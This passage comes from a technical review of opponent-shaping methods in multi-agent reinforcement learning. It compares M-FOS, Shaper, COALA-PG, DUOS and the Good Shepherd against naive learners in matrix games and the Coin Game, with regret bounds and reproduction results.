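The final policy on its own led the learner to defect. The learner's cooperation at the end of the original runs must therefore have come from how DUOS's policy changed over time. Neither the Stackelberg value nor Chen and Zinger's theorem explains this, because both concern a fixed policy. The closer parallel is Deng and colleagues' Top-then-Bottom plan, in which the optimizer first builds a habit in the learner and then profits from it.

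DUOS's steps are limited, so rapid switching is also unlikely to be what pushes a learner below its secure payoff. M-FOS alternated between rewarding and exploiting the learner, but DUOS could get a similar result by gradually becoming less generous.

The test doesn't show that DUOS earned more than any fixed policy could have. Its final policy was suited to a learner that already cooperated, so it would probably do badly with a learner starting from scratch. A fairer comparison would use the best fixed policy for a run of 50 matches, which the Good Shepherd's training is designed to find. Lee and colleagues didn't enter the Good Shepherd in their tournament, so it remains uncertain how much changing policy during the run helps with these payoffs.

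## Experiments with shapers that see only the history of play

A shaper can use its opponent's moves alone to infer how the opponent is learning, provided it remembers earlier episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such shaper held a PPO learner to −2.8 per round and earned −0.1, well above the long-run limit of −0.5 for no-regret learners. Similar shapers earned more than ordinary learners in grid games, but it is harder to tell how much of that gain came from shaping, and for most of these games there is no theoretical value to compare it with.

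### M-FOS in the Coin Game

In the matrix games, M-FOS received the learner's five probabilities of cooperating as input. In the Coin Game the learner's policy is a neural network, so Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS the history of play instead. They built it from two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The first network processes the record of the last episode and outputs a short list of numbers. The second uses this list as an extra input when choosing moves in the next episode. The second network's memory is cleared after each episode, while the first keeps its memory throughout the run.

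The payoffs are the same as in the LOLA experiments: a player gets 1 point for any coin, and the other player loses 2 if the coin was its colour. The grid has only nine cells, and a learning run consists of 16 episodes of 16 steps. These are the total payoffs for a run:

| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a PPO learner | 44.26 | −24.62 |
| Two PPO learners | 4.25 | 4.25 |
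| Two M-FOS players | 20.56 | 20.56 |

Lu and colleagues also found that the PPO learner came to take more coins of its own colour when it played against M-FOS, which suggests shaping. Judging by the total payoffs, the effect was modest. A coin adds 1 to the players' combined payoff if the player of that colour takes it, and subtracts 1 if the other player does. M-FOS and the learner together scored 19.64, so over 16 episodes they took only about 20 more coins of their own colour than of the other's. Two players who went straight for their own coins would have scored well over 100 (own arithmetic). In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, M-FOS got the learner to cooperate about 95% of the time.

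M-FOS also had far more practice than the learners, having played the game many times by the end of its training, while each learner started from scratch. Khan and colleagues later found that skill alone could stop a newcomer from learning, because an experienced player took the coins before the newcomer could reach them. They solved this by showing each player the grid centred on its own position. Learners then picked up about as many coins as their experienced opponents.

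### One network with a longer memory

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory that a shaper may need, history and context. History is the record of the current episode so far. It lets a player reward or punish the opponent's recent moves, as tit-for-tat does. Context is the record of the whole learning run so far, which shows how the opponent's behaviour has changed from one update to the next. The Good Shepherd has no context and a history of at most one round. M-FOS has both but needs two networks.

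Their own algorithm, Shaper, has a single recurrent network. The network keeps its memory across all episodes of a run and clears it only when a new learner arrives. Its parameters are fixed during a run, so any information about a particular learner is held in its memory. In the matrix games, Shaper has 1,104 parameters, compared with 5,360 for M-FOS.

Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, a method that tests slightly altered copies of a network. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tested 1,000 copies at a time over complete learning runs. One version of the Good Shepherd also used evolution strategies.

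One complication is that a learner usually plays many games in parallel and updates from all of them at once. Shaper keeps a separate memory for each game. With 100 parallel games, each memory covers only 1% of the play behind the learner's next update. Khan and colleagues therefore tried mixing each memory with the average of all of them:

$$h_b \leftarrow \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} h_{b'} + (1-\lambda)\,h_b.$$

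Here $h_b$ is the memory for game $b$, $B$ is the number of parallel games and $\lambda$ is the weight of the average. In their tests, averaging helped only M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, where it made training faster. Shaper did as well without it. The researchers suggest that parallel matrix games may be too similar for the average to add much.

In the prisoner's dilemma with 100 episodes of 100 rounds, Shaper earned −0.1 and the PPO learner −2.8. M-FOS earned −0.6 against the same kind of learner. Shaper's payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in almost every round, while Shaper cooperated in only a tenth of them. The learner could have earned at least −2 by always defecting, so its average regret was at least 0.8. At a regret of 0.8, the inequality derived earlier for M-FOS caps the optimizer's payoff at −0.1, which is what Shaper got (own arithmetic). The regret is probably this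 large because a PPO learner that almost always cooperates collects few examples of what happens when it defects.

Khan and colleagues describe these figures as converged payoffs, so the figures may leave out the early episodes, in which a shaper still has to build up cooperation. This means they aren't strictly comparable with Lu and colleagues' whole-run averages. In matching pennies, Shaper earned 0.9 and M-FOS 0.8.

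### What Shaper loses without context

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of context by comparing Shaper with a version without it. The table gives the shaper's payoff per round, with the learner's in brackets.

| Test | Shaper | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, learner stops updating after 2 episodes | −0.8 (−2.0) | −1.25 (−1.75) |
| Matching pennies, episodes of 2 rounds | 0.5 (−0.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |
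| Matching pennies, episodes of 100 rounds | 0.5 (−0.5) | 0.5 (−0.5) |

In the first test, the learner suddenly stops learning, so the best plan is to stop shaping and exploit whatever policy it has at that point. Shaper did this, defecting whether the learner had stopped at a cooperative policy or at defection. The version without context kept using the policy it would have used to shape a learner.

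In matching pennies, the reduced version of Shaper cleared its memory after each episode. (The results table labels this version as lacking history, but according to the text it lacks context.) When episodes had two rounds, it saw almost no play from which to infer the learner's policy, and it earned 0. With 100 rounds, it did as well as the full Shaper because it could infer the learner's current policy during the episode and exploit it until the next update.

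The last row shows that a shaper can beat the long-run limit of 0 in matching pennies without steering the learner's updates, if the learner keeps a predictable policy for 100 rounds. This doesn't contradict the limit, which assumes a learner with low regret over whole policies.

### Games on a larger grid

The largest games in Khan and colleagues' experiments put a matrix game on an 8-by-8 grid. In the version based on the prisoner's dilemma, players walk around collecting Cooperate and Defect coins and see only the part of the grid in front of them. A player that has collected at least one coin can interact with another by firing a beam at it. Both then receive the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's probability of cooperating is the share of its coins that are Cooperate coins. For example, a player with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability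 25%. The players and coins then return to the grid, and collecting starts again.

The table shows payoffs per episode against a naive learner trained with PPO, averaged over 100 runs. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. The "trained naive learner" is a control that has finished training and plays a fixed policy against a new naive learner.

| Player | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | Matching pennies on a grid |
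|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Trained naive learner | 0.70, −0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 | −0.17, 0.17 |
| New naive learner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

In the Coin Game, the control earned only 0.70, so general skill doesn't explain Shaper's 4.63. But the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, earned even more. Khan and colleagues found that the current positions in the Coin Game often reveal what just happened. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same cell, one player has very likely just taken the other's coin. A player can punish the theft without remembering anything. They concluded that the game is a poor test for shapers with memory.

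In the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, Shaper earned four times as much as a naive learner did, but it didn't extort its opponent. That opponent, also a naive learner, earned nearly as much as Shaper, and it earned more than M-FOS or the Good Shepherd when it played against them. All the players earned more than they would have from mutual defection.

Shaper achieved this partly by limiting what the learner could do, whereas an optimizer in a matrix game can only change the payoffs of the learner's actions. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the Defect coins, so the learner was left with Cooperate coins. The learner then got some reward for interacting with a cooperative mix and came to seek one out itself. By the end of the run, about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of Shaper's were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for two naive learners.

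M-FOS did little better than a naive learner when trained with PPO. When trained with evolution strategies, it earned about twice as much in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid and three times as much in the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary training worked over such long runs.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

Evolution strategies score a network by its total payoff over whole runs, so they don't identify which moves helped. A policy gradient assigns credit to each move separately. Meulemans and colleagues worked out how to assign this credit when the opponent learns from many parallel games, and called their algorithm COALA-PG.

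Suppose the learner plays $B$ games in parallel and makes one update after each episode, using all of them. The shaper uses the same parameters $\mu$ in every game but sees a separate history $h_t^b$ in each. The probability of a complete run is a product of many factors, and $\mu$ appears only in those for the shaper's own moves. The learner's moves and updates depend on what it has experienced, not directly on $\mu$. The gradient of the shaper's expected return per game is therefore

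$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t} \nabla_\mu \log \pi_\mu\big(a_t^b \mid h_t^b\big)\;\frac{1}{B}\left(R_t^b + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} F_t^{b'}\right)\right].$$

Here $a_t^b$ is the shaper's move in round $t$ of game $b$, $R_t^b$ is what the shaper earns in that game from this move to the end of the episode, and $F_t^{b'}$ is what it earns in game $b'$ in all later episodes. A move in one game can't affect the others during the current episode. But once the learner updates, it uses its new policy in all $B$ games, so the credit for the move includes the later payoffs from all of them.

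Suppose a shaper plays 16 parallel games with a learner and gives up 1 point now by rewarding the learner's cooperation in one of them. The learner becomes slightly more cooperative, so the shaper later earns 0.2 points more in each game, or 3.2 points in total (own arithmetic).

| Payoffs credited to the move | Credit |
|---|---|
| This game, current episode only | −1 |
| This game, current and later episodes | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
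| This game now, all 16 games later | −1 + 16 × 0.2 = 2.2 |

Only the last calculation shows that the move was worthwhile. A player that counts benefits only until the end of the episode is a naive learner. A player that also counts later episodes, but only in the same game, misses 15/16 of the benefit, and this share grows with the number of games the learner plays in parallel.

Khan and colleagues averaged memories to try to give each game's memory information about the other games. COALA-PG addresses the same problem by using the other games' payoffs in training, while keeping the histories separate.

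The formula contains only first derivatives of the shaper's own move probabilities. LOLA needs the second derivative $\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta V_L$ to predict how its policy will change the learner's next step. COALA-PG gets this information from experience. If certain moves tend to make the learner more cooperative, higher payoffs follow them in the simulated runs. But the credit for a single move is noisy because it includes everything that happens in all games for the rest of the run, most of which has nothing to do with that move, so the shaper needs a lot of simulated play.

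Meulemans and colleagues report that COALA-PG shaped naive learners better and received more reward than the other methods they tried. They also tested it in a larger game in which apples grow only if the players keep pollution down, and each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans. Average pollution was lower and there were more apples with COALA-PG than with the baselines.

In another test in the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG and M-FOS trained against each other and against naive learners. COALA-PG led M-FOS to cooperate, with average payoffs of 0.850 for COALA-PG and 0.853 for M-FOS. The paper doesn't test COALA-PG against LOLA, but predicts that it would extort LOLA much as it extorts naive learners, because COALA-PG would find out how LOLA learns by playing new LOLA players in run after run, while LOLA would never see the updates that COALA-PG makes between runs.

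### Learners that adapt within an episode

In all these experiments, the learner changes its parameters between episodes, while the shaper keeps its parameters fixed during the run. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained sequence models, networks that choose each move based on everything they have seen so far, against a varied set of other players. The models learned to find a good response to an unfamiliar player within a single episode, adapting as a learning algorithm would even though their parameters don't change during the episode. Weis and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning with such models and varied opponents leads to cooperation.

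Such a model can take the place of the learner in the theorems. If it reliably finds a best response to an unchanging policy, an optimizer can commit to a good policy and expect close to its Stackelberg value once the model has adapted. Whether the optimizer can earn more depends on how the model reacts when the other player's behaviour changes. A model that is slow to revise its initial estimate of the other player's behaviour could be exploited by the same kind of plan as a mean-based learner (own inference).

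### How the methods fared in reproduction

Lee and colleagues reimplemented several shapers for the tournament in which they tested DUOS. They wrote down each check and its pass mark in advance, except for one additional test of COALA-PG.

| Method | Check | Pass mark | Result | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma, short runs | 3.15 | 2.97 | Entered with a warning |
| Shaper | Matching pennies, both roles | 0.34 and 0.52 | 0.72 and 0.76 | Entered |
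| M-FOS | Coin Game, shaper's and learner's totals | At least 33.2, at most −18.5 | 70.89, −75.00 | Entered with a warning |
| COALA-PG | Training against naive learners | 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Entered |
| COALA-PG | Training in a mixed group | 0.5 | 0.035 | Not used |
| LOQA | Published policy | 2 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 at best | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Published policy | Set in advance | 0 of 6 runs | Excluded |

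Shaper's failure in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence about the published payoff of −0.1, because Lee and colleagues didn't try to reproduce that number. Their tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds, a tenth as many rounds as the original experiment's 100 episodes of 100. A Shaper trained for the longer format earned 3.63 in that format but only 2.67 in the tournament format. Lee and colleagues wanted a Shaper trained for the tournament format to recover at least half of this loss, and one of three runs did.

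The figure of 3.63 gives some reason for caution about the original result. It represents 79% of the gain over mutual defection that the theoretical benchmark allows, while Khan and colleagues' −0.1 represents 127% (own arithmetic). The comparison is only suggestive, because the two games have different payoffs and the two figures may cover different parts of the run.

In the tournament itself, Shaper earned 3.53 against the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, or 76% of the benchmark gain. In matching pennies it earned only 0.13 against the naive learner, compared with 0.47 for M-FOS, although it had easily passed its own check in that game. Lee and colleagues had trained Shaper against a PPO learner, while the tournament's naive learner follows its exact gradient, so Shaper may have learned to exploit behavior specific to PPO.

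COALA-PG came last of nine in the prisoner's dilemma. It earned 2.02 against the naive learner, which earned 1.93, and achieved only 31% of the benchmark gain (own arithmetic). Meulemans and colleagues haven't released their code, so Lee and colleagues reconstructed the algorithm from its description. They trained it on runs of 20 matches of 10 rounds each, against a PPO learner with a small step size. In the tournament, it played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a learner with a different update rule. The result shows that this version didn't transfer well to new conditions, but not how COALA-PG would have done with training suited to the tournament.

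The two excluded methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, both shape an opponent by means of estimates of how good each move is for it. Advantage Alignment changes the quantity that a policy gradient uses to judge moves. For two players $i$ and $j$, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give it as

$$A^{*}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^i_k\right)A^j_t,$$

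where $A^i_t$ is how much better than average the moves in round $t$ are for player $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If play has gone well for player $i$ so far, the extra term favours moves that help player $j$. If it has gone badly, the term favours moves that hurt player $j$.

Lee and colleagues found no released code for Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiment, and the original paper didn't give the payoffs, so they had to guess the implementation and the payoffs. LOQA learned its published policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none with the released code's settings. Three runs are few for a method whose results vary between runs. These failures leave open whether either method works as published.

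Duque and colleagues report that Advantage Alignment agents reached a higher total wealth than PPO agents in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, including PPO agents with an added reward for sustainable investment. For this comparison, they made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise the game wasn't a social dilemma. The experiment measures how well a group does together, but not how much an agent gains by exploiting a naive learner.

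In the Coin Game, by contrast, M-FOS earned much more than Lu and colleagues had reported, averaging 70.89 instead of 44.26. The learner lost 75.00 instead of 24.62. The combined payoff was slightly negative (own arithmetic), so the players took more coins of the other's colour than of their own. M-FOS exploited the learner more heavily than in the reported results, but the players weren't more cooperative.

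The tournament provides another check on the role of skill. DUOS's update rule for the Coin Game was practically the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning, with no shaping. DUOS still earned 0.230 per step against a PPO learner, compared with 0.411 for M-FOS and 0.534 for Shaper. So an ordinary learner that started from scratch and improved faster than its opponent could earn more than half as much as M-FOS.

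### The missing benchmark

The shapers' payoffs in the matrix games can be compared with a Stackelberg value, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues give such a value for the larger games. Calculating one would require finding the learner's best response to every policy that the optimizer might commit to. Two equations for the average payoffs made this search unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, but the Coin Game has no such shortcut. Its two players and two coins can be arranged in 6,561 ways, and a policy may also depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode. Finding a best response to even one policy is a full reinforcement-learning problem. On the larger grids, players also see only part of the game's state, and training a single shaper took about five days on eight GPUs.

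Matching pennies on a grid is an exception. Players can interact only after both have collected a coin, so either player can guarantee 0 by never collecting one. Because the game is zero-sum, its Stackelberg value is therefore 0 (own derivation). The Good Shepherd earned 0, while Shaper earned 0.14 and M-FOS 0.11. Shaper and M-FOS also beat the Stackelberg value in ordinary matching pennies.

For the other games, a search for the best fixed policy can give a lower bound on the Stackelberg value, because no commitment can earn more than that value against a learner that best responds. The Good Shepherd trains by searching for a good commitment. Khan and colleagues let learners train against the finished policy until payoffs settled, for 5,000 episodes in the Coin Game and 1,000 in the grid games. If the learners had found a best response by then, these payoffs are valid lower bounds.

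| Game | Good Shepherd after long play | Shaper after long play |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 5.38 | 5.21 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 15.43 | 21.94 |

In the Coin Game, Shaper didn't exceed the lower bound, so its payoff gives no evidence that changing policy during the run helped. In the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, Shaper earned 6.5 more than the lower bound. It may have beaten the Stackelberg value, or the search may have missed better commitments. The second explanation seems more likely, because the learner earned as much as Shaper, and a fixed policy with enough memory to reward cooperation might achieve the same.

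Such a bound can be loose. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the Good Shepherd scored −1.0 against a PPO learner, achieving only two thirds of the gain over mutual defection that a player can approach by committing to a strategy.

The Coin Game bound is probably loose too. If both players took only their own coins, each would collect one about every 1.4 steps and earn roughly 0.6 per step, allowing for cells that hold both coins. Suppose the optimizer leaves the learner's coins alone until the learner deliberately takes one of the optimizer's, and then takes every coin it can for the rest of the episode. The learner would gain about 1 point by taking that coin and lose about half a point in each remaining step, so it should cooperate until the last two or three steps. The optimizer would then earn between 6 and 7 per episode, more than any shaper earned in Khan and colleagues' experiments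 (own rough estimate).

This policy needs to remember whether the learner has broken the truce, but the Good Shepherd's network has no memory. A better search would use a recurrent network that clears its memory after each episode, like the reduced version of Shaper in matching pennies. It would also have to check that the learner best responds, by training several new learners against the finished policy and using the one that gets the highest payoff of its own. If a learner got stuck at a poor response that favored the optimizer, the optimizer's measured payoff could exceed the Stackelberg value and would no longer be a lower bound on it.

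## How long play lasts and how fast the learner moves

The theorems' benchmarks are limits as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but most learners in the experiments make 100 updates or fewer. Over 100 updates, even a learner with a regret guarantee can lose 0.26 per round in matching pennies, more than the 0.20 that M-FOS gained in that game. The learner's step size largely determines how much of that possible loss an optimizer can gain.

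### Counting in updates

In the shaping experiments the learner updates only after each episode, so an episode corresponds to one round in the theorems. A run of 100 episodes with 100 rounds each contains 10,000 moves by each player but only 100 updates by the learner.

| Setting | Learner updates | Discount within an episode | Weight of later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret theorems | Unlimited | None | Equal |
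| LOLA | Plans for 1 | 0.96 (0.9 in matching pennies) | Only the next update counts |
| Meta-MAPG, prisoner's dilemma | Plans for up to 7 | Not compared here | Equal |
| M-FOS, matrix games | 100 | 0.96 | 0.99 per episode (PPO version) |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 16 | 0.96 for the learner | 0.99 per episode |
| DUOS, training | 100 | 0.96 | Early matches count more |
| DUOS tournament, matrix games | 50 | None in the scores | Equal |
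| DUOS tournament, Coin Game | 16 | None in the scores | Equal |

The figure for Meta-MAPG comes from Lu and colleagues. The last update of a run comes too late to affect the scores, so only 15 updates count in a run of 16 episodes.

The objectives of M-FOS and DUOS give early gains more weight than later ones, which makes a run effectively even shorter for the shaper and favours quick gains over long preparation. With a discount of 0.99 per episode, the first 50 of M-FOS's 100 episodes carry 62% of the weight. DUOS's objective gives 44% of the weight to the first 11 of its 101 policies (own arithmetic).

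How far the learner moves also depends on how much training each update includes. In the matrix games, a naive learner takes one gradient step per update, while the PPO learner in Lu and colleagues' Coin Game goes through each batch of play 80 times before the next episode.

### What a regret guarantee allows in 100 updates

If a memory-one policy always makes the same choice in each of its five situations, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible policies. Suppose a learner uses Multiplicative Weights to choose among $N$ policies, with payoffs between −1 and 1. With the best step size for $T$ updates, the standard bound on its total regret is

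$$2\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

For 32 policies and 100 updates, the bound is 26.3, or 0.26 per episode. In matching pennies, the learner should also have the option of tossing a fair coin in every round, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0. Adding this as a 33rd policy hardly changes the bound. The bound per episode falls slowly as the run gets longer (own arithmetic).

| Updates | Average regret allowed |
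|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

The next table compares this with how far learners fell short of a payoff they could have secured. Their regret was at least as large as that shortfall. The last column adjusts the bound to each game's range of payoffs (own arithmetic).

| Shaper and game | Episodes | Learner's average shortfall | Average regret allowed |
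|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| M-FOS, matching pennies | 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DUOS, tournament prisoner's dilemma | 50 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| DUOS, tournament matching pennies | 50 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| M-FOS, tournament matching pennies | 50 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 0.8 | 0.39 |

The first four results are small enough to be consistent with this guarantee. The learners in the last two rows did worse than the guarantee allows, though the Shaper figure may leave out the early episodes.

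These numbers only illustrate the scale of possible losses, since a finite run can refute a particular bound but not a no-regret claim. A loss of 0.20 per round in matching pennies would exceed this bound only after about 175 updates. The bound also depends on how many options the learner has. With just heads and tails, it is 0.12 for 100 updates, and a loss of 0.20 would exceed it. Hartline's bound gave 0.33 for that case earlier because it has a larger constant.

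### What an optimizer can collect from Multiplicative Weights

A regret bound limits how much a learner can lose, but it doesn't establish whether an optimizer can make it lose that much. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) answers this question for zero-sum games in which the learner uses Multiplicative Weights with a constant step size $\eta$ and the optimizer knows the game and the learner's rule.

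They start with continuous time, in which the learner reacts without delay. If $x$ is the optimizer's average mix over the whole game and $v_i(x)$ is what it earns per unit of time when the learner plays action $i$, its total payoff is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln m - \ln \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\eta T v_i(x)}\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of the learner's actions. Only the average mix appears in this formula, so the order of the optimizer's moves makes no difference and a constant mix is optimal. The best total is at least the game's value times $T$, and at most $(\ln m)/\eta$ more.

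This extra payoff comes from the time the learner needs to find its best response. Suppose one of its two actions always loses a point to the optimizer and the other loses nothing. The learner starts by playing both with equal probability and gradually stops playing the losing action. With $\eta = 0.1$, the optimizer collects about 7 points in total, however long play lasts (own example). The optimizer gains nothing this way from a constant mix if every learner action is a best response to it. That is the case in matching pennies, where the optimizer can get at most 0 in continuous time.

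In discrete time, the learner can react to a round only after it ends, and the optimizer can profit from this delay by alternating between its two choices. In the version of matching pennies below, the optimizer wins if the choices match, and the learner's step size is 0.5.

| Round | Learner's probability of heads | Optimizer plays | Optimizer earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Tails | 0 |
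| 2 | 0.73 | Heads | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | Heads | 0.46 |

After a round of tails, heads has the better record for the learner, so the learner leans toward heads. The optimizer then plays heads and wins more often than it loses. This also evens out the learner's record, and the pattern repeats. Assos and colleagues calculate the total as

$$\frac{T}{2}\tanh(\eta),$$

which is close to $\eta T/2$ for small steps. They also prove that when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the best plan in discrete time can't earn more than $\eta T/2$ above the best plan in continuous time.

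For small steps, the gain from the delay in a single round is about $\eta/2$ times the variance of the optimizer's payoff over the learner's possible actions. In matching pennies at even odds, that variance is 1, the maximum for these payoffs. The optimizer can do slightly better than strict alternation if the learner observes its exact mix. In the first round, it plays tails with probability 75%, which makes the learner slightly favor heads. If the optimizer then alternates, starting with heads, the learner favors the optimizer's next move in every round. This raises the optimizer's average payoff from $\tanh(\eta)/2$ to $\tanh(\eta/2)$. With $\eta = 1$ the average rises from 0.38 to 0.46, but with $\eta = 0.1$ the difference is negligible (own derivation).

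The same idea works in other zero-sum games if the learner has two best responses to the optimizer's safest mix and these give different payoffs against some action in that mix. The optimizer alternates between two mixes that average to the safest one, each making a different one of the learner's two responses better. Assos and colleagues show that the optimizer's gain is then proportional to $\eta T$.

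The learner can't make both kinds of gain small by choosing its step size. Small steps make it slow to find its best response, while large steps make it overreact to the last round. The two ceilings add up to

$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

This sum is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{2(\ln m)/T}$, where it equals the standard regret bound used above.

Planning for a finite game is much harder when the payoffs aren't zero-sum. Assos and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a plan against a Follow the Leader learner within a factor $1-\epsilon$ of the best in time polynomial in the size of the game, the number of rounds and $1/\epsilon$. Their proof uses games in which the best plan may be only one point better than the alternatives, so it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that finds plans whose loss per round vanishes in long games.

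### The wider class of regularised learners

These gains aren't peculiar to Multiplicative Weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, study Follow-the-Regularized-Leader algorithms, which choose the mix

$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\; \big[\eta\,\langle S_t, y\rangle - h(y)\big].$$

$S_t$ lists the total past payoff of each of the learner's actions, and the regulariser $h$ discourages the learner from committing too strongly to the action with the highest total so far. If $h$ is negative entropy, the algorithm is Multiplicative Weights. If $h$ is half the squared length of $y$, the algorithm is a form of gradient ascent that projects the accumulated totals onto the set of mixes. Unlike the projected learner in the corner-switching game, this one depends only on the totals.

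When the optimizer plays a fixed safest mix, its total gain is of order $N_{\text{sub}}/\eta$, where $N_{\text{sub}}$ is the number of learner actions that aren't best responses to the mix. The learner starts with some probability on each of these actions and needs time to remove it. With the squared-length regulariser, the probabilities reach zero after a finite time. With entropy they never reach zero, but the total gain still levels off. The gain doesn't always grow in proportion to $N_{\text{sub}}$, because the constants also depend on the size of the game. For Multiplicative Weights, the total gain is still at most $(\ln m)/\eta$.

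If there are no such actions, the optimizer can alternate between two mixed strategies, as in the construction by Assos and colleagues. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this usually works in random games with payoffs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, provided the learner's steps are small. The probability that it works is at least 59% in games with three actions per player and 99.9% in games with 30. The gain grows in proportion to $\eta T$, but with 30 actions per player the guaranteed constant is below $10^{-18}$ (own arithmetic from their formula), so the theorem provides little information about the size of the gain.

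Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also simulated learners using three regularisers, with step sizes $\eta = T^{-\beta}$ for $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In a game with two bad actions for the learner, the gain from a fixed mix grew as $T^{\beta}$. In rock-paper-scissors, a fixed even mix earned exactly the game's value, while alternating gained in proportion to $T^{1-\beta}$ for $\beta$ below 1. The patterns were less clear when learners saw only the payoff of their chosen action, which Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis think is due to noise.

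In the rock-paper-scissors simulation, the optimizer alternated between playing rock 5/9 of the time and 1/9 of the time, splitting the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Against Multiplicative Weights with a small step size $\eta$, this earns about $\eta/27$ per round. Cycling through pure rock, paper and scissors earns about $\eta/3$, nine times as much (own arithmetic).

This wider class is also closer to the naive learners in the experiments. With two actions and very small steps, gradient ascent on a logit is a Follow-the-Regularized-Leader algorithm whose regulariser is a sum of terms $\theta(p)$ with slope $\theta'(p) = 2\ln p - 1/p$ (own derivation). With larger steps, this is only approximately true.

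### M-FOS's gain in matching pennies

M-FOS's opponent was a naive learner with a memory-one policy, not a Multiplicative Weights learner, so the rates above don't strictly apply. But we can convert its speed to a comparable rate for a simplified learner that adjusts only its probability of heads.

The step size was 2.5 on the per-round scale. At even odds, if the optimizer plays the same side throughout an episode, the simplified learner's logit changes by $2.5 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 1.25$. Multiplicative Weights would change it by $2\eta$, so the two learners move equally fast at $\eta = 0.625$ (own arithmetic).

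| Plan and learner | Optimizer's average gain |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for Multiplicative Weights with $\eta = 0.625$ | 0.31 |
| Strict alternation against that learner | 0.28 |
| Six-episode cycle against the simplified naive learner | 0.29 |
| M-FOS against the real naive learner | 0.20 |
| Strict alternation against Multiplicative Weights tuned for 100 rounds | 0.06 |

M-FOS's gain is therefore about what one would expect against a learner that takes such large steps. A two-action Multiplicative Weights learner tuned for 100 rounds would use a step size of only 0.12. The real naive learner spreads each update over several situations, so each probability moves less. This may be one reason M-FOS earned less than the simplified cycle.

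Large steps alone don't make a learner exploitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned less from the opponent that responded to M-FOS's next policy before each episode than from the ordinary naive learner, which changed its policy much less. The alternating plans work only against a learner that changes its policy a lot in response to the last episode and then has to play the next one without knowing what has changed.

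### Extortion in a short run

In the prisoner's dilemma, a short run limits how harsh an extortion strategy can be and still profit. A higher extortion ratio makes the learner take longer to become cooperative, which leaves fewer episodes in which the extortioner can profit.

The table extends the earlier 50-episode comparison for the Good Shepherd to other run lengths, using the same simplified learner with a step size of 0.1. The shaper either uses the best fixed extortion policy throughout or plays tit-for-tat for five episodes and then becomes more demanding. The figures are this report's own calculations.

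| Episodes | Best fixed share of cooperation returned | Extortion ratio | Fixed policy earns | Changing policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83% | 1.75 | −1.18 | −1.07 |
| 16 | 74% | 2.6 | −0.97 | −0.75 |
| 50 | 64% | 5.0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| 100 | 60% | 7.2 | −0.69 | −0.54 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 24 | −0.56 | −0.50 |

With a fixed policy, the shaper has to run four times as many episodes to halve its distance from the long-run limit of −0.5. With a changing policy, twice as many are enough, because the shaper gives up a fixed total of 4 points in the generous phase. A larger step size has nearly the same effect as a longer run. For the extortioner, 50 episodes with a step size of 0.2 are worth about as much as 100 with a step size of 0.1.

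M-FOS extorted only moderately even against the opponent that responded before each episode, where cooperation didn't need time to build up, so run length can't be the only reason.

### Shapers outside their training conditions

A shaper learns its plan for learners of a certain speed and runs of a certain length. Lee and colleagues tested several shapers under different conditions. The step sizes below are on the per-round scale.

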